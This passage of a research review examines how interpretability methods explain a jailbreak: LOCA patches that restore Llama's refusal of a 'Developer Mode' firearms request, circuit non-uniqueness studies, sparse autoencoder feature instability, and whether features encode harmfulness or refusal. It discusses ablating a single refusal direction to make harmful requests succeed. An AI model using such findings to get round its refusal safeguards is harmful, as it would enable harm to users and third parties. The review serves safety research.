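An experimenter could check whether the two firearms lists describe one process by applying the five layer-3 patches while holding the two layer-11 features at their jailbreak values. If the model complied, the patches must normally work through those features. If it still refused, the patches can cause refusal without changing them.

Two lists from the same layer can't act through each other, but both may act on the same thing in a later layer, as Lee and colleagues' "scam" and "fakes" features both acted on the refusal direction. To test for this, an experimenter could apply each list while holding the refusal direction at its jailbreak value. If neither list then restores the refusal, both depend on that direction.

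When explanations come from different prompts, researchers can use two other tests. In a transfer test, they apply an explanation found on one kind of prompt to another kind. In an interchange test, they move part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another and check whether the output changes accordingly. If explanations transfer and states are interchangeable, the model probably handles both kinds of prompt the same way.

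If two mechanisms are redundant, ablating either one should leave the behaviour intact, and ablating both should end it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related sign of redundancy. If ablating a component damages an isolated circuit more than it damages the full model, something outside the circuit probably serves the same function. In a toy model with deliberately redundant mechanisms, this comparison revealed many parts missing from the extracted circuit.

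Finally, an intervention may change the output for reasons unrelated to the prompt, for instance because it damages the computation. The experimenter can check for this by repeating the patches with values from unrelated prompts. If those work equally well, the effect is not specific to the original values.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

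They first listed every possible circuit in this network, ran each one alone, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we count only values above 0.7. Each interpretation merges two of the neuron's three levels of activity. In a circuit with several such neurons, each can be interpreted either way, so the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons.

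Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from algorithm to network. A network could compute XOR as "at least one input is true, but not both", or as "the first is true without the second, or the second without the first". They took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they set a step to the value it would have had on another input, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed this interchange test perfectly, with a total of 159 placements in the network.

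Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond four made no noticeable further difference. These results are hard to extrapolate to a language model, which is far larger but also performs far more tasks.

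Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations for the XOR network are incompatible by this standard, but they don't necessarily describe separate mechanisms. The OR and AND interpretations in the invented example describe the same neuron with the same activity. The 85 circuits also didn't have to be subset-minimal, so some may differ only by a harmless extra connection.

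The counts do show a failure of identifiability, because neither reproducing the output nor passing an interchange test singled out one explanation, and neither did preferring the simplest. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind that several explanations fit equally well.

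### Separate groups of neurons that flip the same answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer to the first step is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations at the last token of the prompt with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then tended to answer "Simba".

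The experiment used three models with one to two billion parameters. An answer counted as flipped when the model scored the first token of the intermediate answer above the first token of the correct answer. Patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer to 28 of 32 questions, while patching 12 random neurons flipped none.

Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer:

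| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, flipped by two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model scored the correct answer only slightly above the intermediate one. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where this margin was below 4, but for only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation on new questions.

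However, the five-change jailbreak would lead us to expect it. Its five effects total 22 points, so AB and CDE can both reach the required 10. If a refusal required 12, two separate sets would together need 24 points and couldn't both succeed. Yavuz's neurons behaved similarly. A model that added up their individual effects, with one scaling factor, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. The actual effects were about 80% of the sum, which suggests that the neurons' contributions overlap somewhat.

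The separate subsets are weak evidence for separate mechanisms. All 12 neurons may contribute to one total, and when the threshold is low, part of the group is enough to reach it. Calling each subset a mechanism would therefore be misleading.

Part of the effect also didn't depend on which values were patched in. When Yavuz patched the 12 neurons with values from a different two-step question, the margin typically fell by 85% to 92%, which is not quite enough to flip an answer. The patches therefore work partly by disrupting the correct answer. Values from the matching first step reduced the margin by 152% to 189%.

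In transfer tests, the groups were nonetheless tied to their own questions. When Yavuz reworded a question, the most effective subsets generally remained so. When the same neurons received the corresponding first-step values on a different question, the margin typically fell by only 9% to 18%.

Yavuz identified the separate subsets by the first token's scores, without generating full answers from them. For the Lion King question, Yavuz did generate answers with four small subsets in Qwen3-1.7B. Each produced "Simba", but all four contained the same two neurons.

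### A group that passed the usual controls

Before the two-step questions, Yavuz studied a simpler task in which Qwen3-0.6B chose a country's capital from two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that had a large effect when ablated (set to zero). Ablating all 12 reduced the model's margin by 27%, while ablating random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. The effects also carried over to reworded questions, and ablation reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

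Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons' activations carried information about Paris or any other capital, although these results would normally suggest that the neurons help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced the activations with those from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The activations were almost constant across questions, typically varying by about 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53, and the model needed this signal to answer properly.

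A random control shows that the chosen neurons matter more than others, but not what they contribute. Transfer is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the neurons perform a general step in the task or that the model fails on any question without them. For eight of the ten original questions, Yavuz found separate subsets that each had at least half the effect of the full group. Someone who ran only the usual controls could have reported several explanations of how the model recalls a capital without evidence connecting any of them to the capital itself.

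LOCA is less exposed to this problem because it copies activations from another run instead of setting them to zero. But random token matching works, so it is unclear how specific the copied values are. One could repeat LOCA's patches with values from a different harmful request. If the refusal returned just as easily, the patches would be restoring a general harm signal rather than anything specific to firearms. If values from a harmless request also worked, the patches might only be disrupting the jailbreak.

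### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different do different things. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and must predict D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data.

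Researchers extracted circuits from five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted one circuit from each of three prompt sets in four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, for a total of 75 circuits. Their extraction method, ACDC, tests the connections between a model's components in turn and removes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Like the pruning procedure Shrink, ACDC can return different results when several connections could do the same job.

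In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared about 37% of their combined connections on average. Two circuits from the same band shared only about 39%, so most of the difference between circuits had nothing to do with frequency. The low overlap between bands therefore does not show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

For the transfer test, Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared in only one condition to the core that all five conditions shared. If those connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with prompts from their own condition. Instead, the improvement on other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on their own.

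They also ran an interchange test, replacing the model's state at the final token with its state on a donor prompt from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time. Swapping states between bands worked as well as swapping them within a band, to within 0.4 percentage points.

Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Those that appeared in all five conditions alone recovered 67% in the 160-million-parameter model and just 14% in the largest. Many connections therefore seem able to replace one another, and ACDC keeps different ones each time.

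These tests could have missed real differences, so Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Ablating attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

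The same extraction and transfer tests distinguished between different rules in a deliberately clear-cut example. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The result for the frequency bands is therefore not simply a failure of the tests, although differences within a pretrained model may be subtler than those in this example.

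The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* goes slightly further than the evidence. Makou and colleagues found no sign that rare and common words have separate mechanisms. But as they acknowledge, their results fit a model with either one pathway for copying or several independent ones, and deciding between these possibilities would require ablating different circuits together.

### Circuits with almost nothing in common

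In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues argue for the opposite conclusion. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that supply the missing name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". After finding one circuit, they penalised the search for reusing its connections. The two resulting circuits shared only 4.1% of their combined connections, yet each produced the right name every time when run alone.

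Chen and colleagues interpret these circuits as different mechanisms that are active side by side, rather than a main mechanism and a backup, but their results from removing the circuits suggest otherwise. Removing either one reduced the full model's accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, although more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. If the other circuit were an independent mechanism, it should have kept working. It may have failed because the few shared connections were vital, or because the remaining parts of the model interfered. The search also explicitly favoured circuits whose removal would break the task, so it is poorly suited to finding independent mechanisms.

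Another of their results is more consistent with redundancy. A chain of three connections achieved 86.7% accuracy on its own. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who deleted them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered, which is the danger Mueller described.

Explanations can also be unique. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) studied the same kind of sentence in six models with GPT-2's architecture. They tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential attention heads, then checked every single head and pair among all 144 heads. In five of the models, exactly one pair could transfer the answer from one prompt to another more than 90% of the time, while in the sixth this took three heads.

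The choice of parts may account for much of the contrast with Chen and colleagues, who selected from roughly 32,000 connections. A set of only 144 heads allows fewer ties. The threshold matters too. When He and colleagues required 95% success, some of the five models needed three heads, even though the models differed only in their random seeds.

Two models can use the same method even if they need different numbers of heads. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models use the same method without identifying the method itself. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task. If a model's internal representations are at least as close to the other model's as to those of its own variants, the two models probably use the same method.

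They calibrated the test on 600 transformers that used six known algorithms to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two counted. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. Two sorting algorithms can therefore count as one mechanism or two, depending on how fine a distinction one draws.

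### What this suggests about refusals

None of the three main studies looked at jailbreaks or used features from an autoencoder:

| Study | Parts of the explanation | Search | Tests of what the parts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Neurons and connections in tiny networks | Nearly exhaustive | Running circuits alone, interchange |
| Yavuz | Neurons at the last token | All subsets of 12 chosen neurons | Patching, values from other questions, transfer |
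| Makou and colleagues | Connections between components | Greedy, repeated on new prompts | Transfer, interchange, positive control |

Yavuz's two-step experiment is the closest to LOCA, because it also copies a few activations from a related prompt until the output crosses a threshold. The experiment suggests that a jailbreak that barely succeeds will have more alternative explanations than one that succeeds easily. LOCA chooses from millions of patches instead of 12 neurons, which should create even more alternatives. But its features can overlap in ways that individual neurons don't, and Makou and colleagues say that whether circuits made of features are equally non-unique is still an open question.

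Coalson and Hong (2026) give more direct evidence about refusal itself in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They note that refusal involves several features, yet ablating a single refusal direction in four models was enough to make harmful requests succeed far more often. He et al. found the same dependence in five models, where removing one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. The other features evidently couldn't sustain refusal without that direction.

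Coalson and Hong also trained models to have real redundancy. They repeatedly found a refusal direction, ablated it along with the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. The resulting models had several directions that could each support refusal independently, and six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against them only 1.6% of the time on average.

The individual components that feed into a refusal seem less critical. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that no single component was a bottleneck while the rest of a redundant set was present. Ordinary chat models may therefore have many interchangeable contributors to one refusal signal. If so, different LOCA lists at the same layer more likely describe different ways of strengthening that signal than separate refusal mechanisms.

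A jailbreak could still weaken the signal in more than one way. In the firearms case, the words "Developer Mode" and the instruction to fabricate answers could be two separate causes even if both act on the same refusal signal. Patching alone may not show whether they are separate. It could help to delete each from the prompt in turn, then both, and see when the model refuses.

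## How far the features depend on the way they are extracted

LOCA can only patch along directions that an autoencoder has learned. The features an autoencoder learns for a layer make up its feature dictionary, and Kumar and Ahuja used one dictionary per layer. They report that two patches at layer 11 restored the refusal, but that count depends on the dictionary as well as on Llama. With another dictionary for the same layer, a similar change might take one patch or five.

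### One change or two

Consider an activation with only two coordinates. The first measures how much the text concerns weapons, and the second how much it concerns buying something. Dictionary A has one feature for each coordinate, while dictionary B has a feature for "buying weapons" and another for "weapons but not buying":

$$a_1=(1,0),\quad a_2=(0,1),\qquad b_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\quad b_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1).$$

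Suppose the jailbreak's activation is (0, 0), the original's is (1, 1), and the model refuses only if both coordinates reach 0.9. With dictionary A, the first patch moves the activation to (1, 0) and the second moves it to (1, 1). With dictionary B, a single patch along "buying weapons" moves it to (1, 1).

Suppose the original's activation is (1, 0) and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate reaches 0.9. With dictionary A, the "weapons" patch is enough to cause a refusal. With dictionary B, the "buying weapons" patch moves the activation only to (0.5, 0.5), so the other patch is also needed to reach (1, 0).

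| Original's activation | Patches with A | Patches with B | Euclidean distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The rows all describe the same model and the same movement, so only the description changes. A list of patches can be minimum-size for one dictionary but not for another.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain why this should happen in practice. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. Training penalises active features, so it favours the combinations. To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt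 each direction from about four simpler ones on average. An "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into several, including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. These reconstructions were approximate and captured only 55% of the variation in the directions.

Refusal can similarly split into several features. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* and many other studies treat it as one direction, but in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) that direction resembles seven dictionary features, for hedging, official language, apologies and the like. Only one of the seven produces the opening token that carries the causal effect, so the number of features depends on whether we count by resemblance or by effect.

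### The same data, different features

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, but much of the remaining variation in its features comes from the random seed, a number that sets the autoencoder's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. LOCA's Llama dictionaries seem to be about as large, although they describe the residual stream rather than an MLP.

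On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of 32,000 features shared 42% of their features. Even among nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the training objective, which has many solutions that no small adjustment can improve.

A feature with a clear label may not reappear in another run. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

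Small dictionaries are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93% of the features in a 15-feature dictionary matched across five seeds. But 15 features are probably too few to separate the concepts that matter in a jailbreak.

### How researchers match features

A feature's index in one training run doesn't identify it in another, so researchers compare the features' directions. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Paulo and Belrose pair the features of two dictionaries one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They do this once for the encoder and once for the decoder, and count a feature as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with both similarities at 0.7 or more.

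A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. "Weapons" in dictionary A and "buying weapons" in dictionary B have a similarity of 0.707, so they would count as the same feature at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75. The threshold is stricter for real activations than in this example, because they have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose also found that most similarities were either clearly high or clearly low. Still, the right threshold may vary between dictionaries. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 when they compared dictionaries of different sizes.

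A similarity threshold of 0.7 is low for patching. Suppose the original and the jailbreak differ only along a direction $v$, and the closest feature in a second dictionary has similarity $c$ to $v$. A patch along that feature produces only a fraction $c^2$ of the intended movement along $v$, which is 49% when $c = 0.7$. A refusal that took one patch with the first dictionary could then take several with the second, even though the feature counts as having reappeared.

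Two features can also point in the same direction but respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this in image models by ablating a feature, separately ablating its counterpart from another seed, and comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. Similarity above 0.7 was necessary but not sufficient in these settings. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs that exceeded 0.7 for both encoder and decoder failed.

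Li also gives a cheaper measure, which compares what the two features contribute at the layer itself. The squared error, relative to the first feature's contribution, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the features' activity across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. The limit for a pass is 0.25. Two features with identical directions and equal strength would still fail if $\rho$ were 0.8, because the error would be 0.4. This measure disagreed with the full output test on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

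The distinction affects LOCA's labels more than its patches. As a check, Li shuffled the encoders among a dictionary's features but kept the decoder directions in place, and every pair then failed. Such a shuffle would change LOCA's labels but not its patches, which follow the decoder directions.

### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The features may seem more reproducible than in the earlier work because these autoencoders had much smaller dictionaries than the Llama ones, and features needed only similar decoder directions to count as a match.

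Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstructed activations and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels for stable features more often described phrases or broader meanings, and 11% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 39% of the labels for unstable features.

Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but the subspace they spanned (all the directions that can be built by combining them) was similar from run to run. Dictionaries A and B are a simple example, since they share no features but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

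In GPT-2, however, the unstable features effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions. We learn little about a single jailbreak from knowing that a feature lies somewhere in such a large subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

Stability depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder may use at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three seeds at each of three settings on Pythia 70M:

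| Active features per token | Stable, of all features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% |
| 128 | 55.7% |
| 256 | 3.4% |

At the last setting, 69% of the features never became active, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

Lim and colleagues could also predict a feature's stability from a single run. Their classifier used six simple statistics and ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable.

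Stable features and their counterparts were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates showed almost no correlation. The matches therefore seem to be real, and not just a result of features in crowded regions having more near-misses to match. We can't tell from this whether the unstable features share a subspace.

The most optimistic results come from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, they found that about 70% of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had counterparts in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features. Their theory is that autoencoders find the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. Broad features sometimes disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones.

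If chat models behave the same way, a large enough dictionary might contain "weapons", "buying" and "buying weapons" together. One patch would then be enough in both rows of the first table. But the pair "weapons" and "buying" would still restore the refusal in the first row, so the larger dictionary would allow more subset-minimal explanations. The theory is also least reassuring about rare features, which may include those that matter in unusual prompts.

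### A penalty that makes dictionaries more stable

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make training less dependent on the seed by adding a penalty on large weights,

$$\lambda_w\big(\|W_e\|^2+\|W_d\|^2\big).$$

Every decoder direction had a fixed length of one, so the penalty effectively applied only to the encoder. On Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the proportion of live features shared across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. The proportion of steering attempts that succeeded also rose, from 6.3% to 13.0%.

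However, about 90% of the features died. In the dictionaries that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, while the number of shared features grew from at most about 330 to about 600. Of the 300 surviving features they sampled, 115 didn't receive a valid label, and the steering result excludes these. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare their method with an ordinary dictionary of that size. The missing features could be the ones that matter for jailbreaks.

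Stability figures can also vary widely between studies. In their runs without the penalty, fewer than 10% of features had a similar decoder direction in another run, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% stable at a similar setting on the same small model. Training length may explain part of the gap. In Lim and colleagues' runs, the stable share of the features they could classify rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

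### Do unstable features matter for jailbreaks?

If unstable features hardly affect a model's predictions, their instability arguably matters little for how well a dictionary describes ordinary text. It could matter more for jailbreaks, because LOCA looks for the patch that matters most at one token of one unusual prompt, and a feature that contributes almost nothing on average could still be decisive there. Gerasimov and colleagues would not have found such cases, because they measured the effect of removing random groups of features on ordinary text.

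Judging by the firearms labels, the two lists may differ in stability. "Harmful requests" and "requests to generate code", from layer 11, resemble the meaningful labels that stable features tend to have. "Full stops in text on chemical companies", from layer 3, sounds more like an unstable feature. Instability also tended to be lower in later layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. This is only a guess, since no published study appears to have checked whether the features in jailbreak explanations are stable.

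*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports such a check for other features. The ten features it highlights had an average similarity of 0.98 to their counterparts in a second run, compared with 0.93 for the whole dictionary. More than 99.5% of the features also kept the same index, which suggests that both runs started from the same weights. If so, this was an easier test than one in which the second run started from new weights.

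A conclusion can also stay the same when the extracted features change. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten autoencoders on an image classifier, each with a different seed. Each autoencoder learned different features, but all ten led to similar conclusions about which image classes were easiest to disrupt. The main point of a jailbreak explanation, such as a weakened harm signal, might likewise stay the same while the individual features change.

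### Testing one explanation

To test the layer-11 explanation, a researcher would first train several new dictionaries for that layer, varying both the seed and the order of the training data. Lim and colleagues warn that a shared order probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Public dictionaries may not be enough, because Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection, which LOCA used for Gemma 2, started from the same seed.

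The next step is to add dictionaries of other sizes, chosen by a rule that the researcher fixes in advance. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) has a rule that can serve as an example. It picks the dictionary of a different size for the same layer whose average number of active features is closest to that of the first dictionary. It rejects any dictionary that leaves more than half the variation in the activations unexplained, or more than twice as much as the first dictionary leaves.

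The researcher then reruns LOCA with each dictionary, keeping the prompts, token matching and refusal test the same. They look for a counterpart to each original patch in the new list and report the results at several thresholds. Before treating two features' labels as equivalent, they check that both features are active on the same tokens.

Comparing subspaces requires another measure. For two lists that patch the same token, let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span each list's directions, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ columns. The overlap is

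$$\frac{\|Q_1^{\top}Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where the numerator adds up the squares of all the entries in the product. The result is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the first row of the weapons example, dictionary A's two patches span the whole plane, so the overlap with dictionary B's single patch is 1, although no two features have a similarity above 0.71. Two unrelated sets of five directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.001, so a high overlap between short lists would be hard to explain by chance.

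The overlap doesn't measure how far or in which direction the patches move the activations. Li's output test can account for this if the researcher applies each complete list instead of ablating single features, then compares the changes the lists cause in the model's final activations.

Directions in different layers aren't directly comparable. For layer 3, the researcher can instead measure the change that the layer-3 patches cause at layer 11, then calculate how much of that change lies in the subspace that the layer-11 lists use.

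Finally, the lists may differ because of ties within a single dictionary. Rerunning LOCA on the original dictionary with Russell's rule against reusing earlier changes would show how much the lists differ from ties alone. Differences between dictionaries would be evidence that the explanation depends on the dictionary only if they were larger than that.

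## What these explanations show about what a model represents

Suppose that several dictionaries all gave the layer-11 explanation of the firearms jailbreak. It would then be tempting to argue as follows, with F standing for the "harmful requests" feature:

1. Raising F to its value on the plain request helps to restore the refusal.
2. F responds to harmful requests, as its label says.
3. So the model represents harmfulness through F, and the jailbreak worked by suppressing F.

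Besides the two premises, the conclusion requires that the patch work through the model's normal mechanism, that the label be right, and that no other feature can have the same effect. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. Navigating with the map uses its information about streets, while soaking up spilled milk with it does not. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but it doesn't represent that ink, because nothing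 its owner does in relation to ink depends on the map.

A patch that restores one refusal is evidence that F can affect what the model does on that prompt. It doesn't show that the behaviour is robust or that the model uses F's information about harm, since the patch might work for reasons unrelated to that information. However, none of Yetman's conditions requires uniqueness, so F could represent harmfulness even if ten other features did too. In that case, it would be misleading to say that the jailbreak worked by suppressing F.

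### When a patch works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output. The second affects the output but has the same value on both prompts. Let the original prompt's activation be (2, 0) and the jailbreak's be (0, 0). Copying the original's whole activation into the jailbreak run gives (2, 0), which doesn't change the output. Patching only along the direction halfway between the two coordinates gives (1, 1), which changes the output because the second coordinate now has a value it had on neither prompt. An experimenter would count this as a success, although the prompts' activations don't differ here in any way that affects the output.

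*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate hidden pathways whose output seems to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis. These cases are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

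One useful check is to compare a partial patch with a patch of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, analyse this comparison. Let $w$ be the gradient of an output score and $\Delta$ the difference between the two activations. For perpendicular directions $d_i$ of length one that together span the space, the effects of the partial patches approximately add up to the effect of the whole:

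$$w\cdot\Delta=\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta).$$

If $w=(3,-2)$ and $\Delta=(1,1)$, the first coordinate contributes 3 and the second −2, for a total of 1. Patching only the first coordinate has three times the effect of patching the whole activation because it leaves out the second coordinate's negative contribution. The larger effect doesn't mean that the first coordinate represents the concept more purely.

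Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same ratio in a real model. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, its answer moved three times as far when they patched one learned direction just before the output as when they switched the entire review. They had trained this direction with a common objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared. They ran this comparison on fourteen models.

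LOCA doesn't train its directions, but it picks the patch with the largest predicted effect from tens of millions of candidates, which could favour the same kind of excess. In the example with the idle coordinate, LOCA would give the halfway direction a good score, because the output is sensitive to it and the two prompts differ along it. Checking for this would take one extra run per patch, in which the whole activation is copied at the same token. If F alone had a larger effect than the whole activation, the size of its effect would not be good evidence that F carries the harm signal.

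### Harmfulness or refusal?

The label may be wrong even if the patch works for the right reason. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 label the same features using different sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled one feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given a mixed set, and "Unsupported modality request" when given a set of requests that models lack the ability to fulfil. A feature may also be broader than any label a person would think of. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) looked for a representation of impossibility and found that the model more readily represents something vaguer, roughly that a statement is hard to read in an ordinary way.

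For "harmful requests", the most likely confusion is between harmfulness and refusal. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a feature that tracks one will also seem to track the other. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the accepted harmful requests had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing markers, their activations were similar to those of other accepted requests. So the activations mainly reflected harmfulness at the first position and the model's coming decision to accept or refuse at the second. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular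 in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so a test for refusal can't tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No".

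A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post that summarises the paper, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the paper's authors agreed that the refusal direction may do something shallow, such as triggering the words models use to refuse. This is a stronger objection to the name "refusal direction" than to the distinction between harmfulness and refusal, because only the harmfulness direction made the model call a cake recipe harmful.

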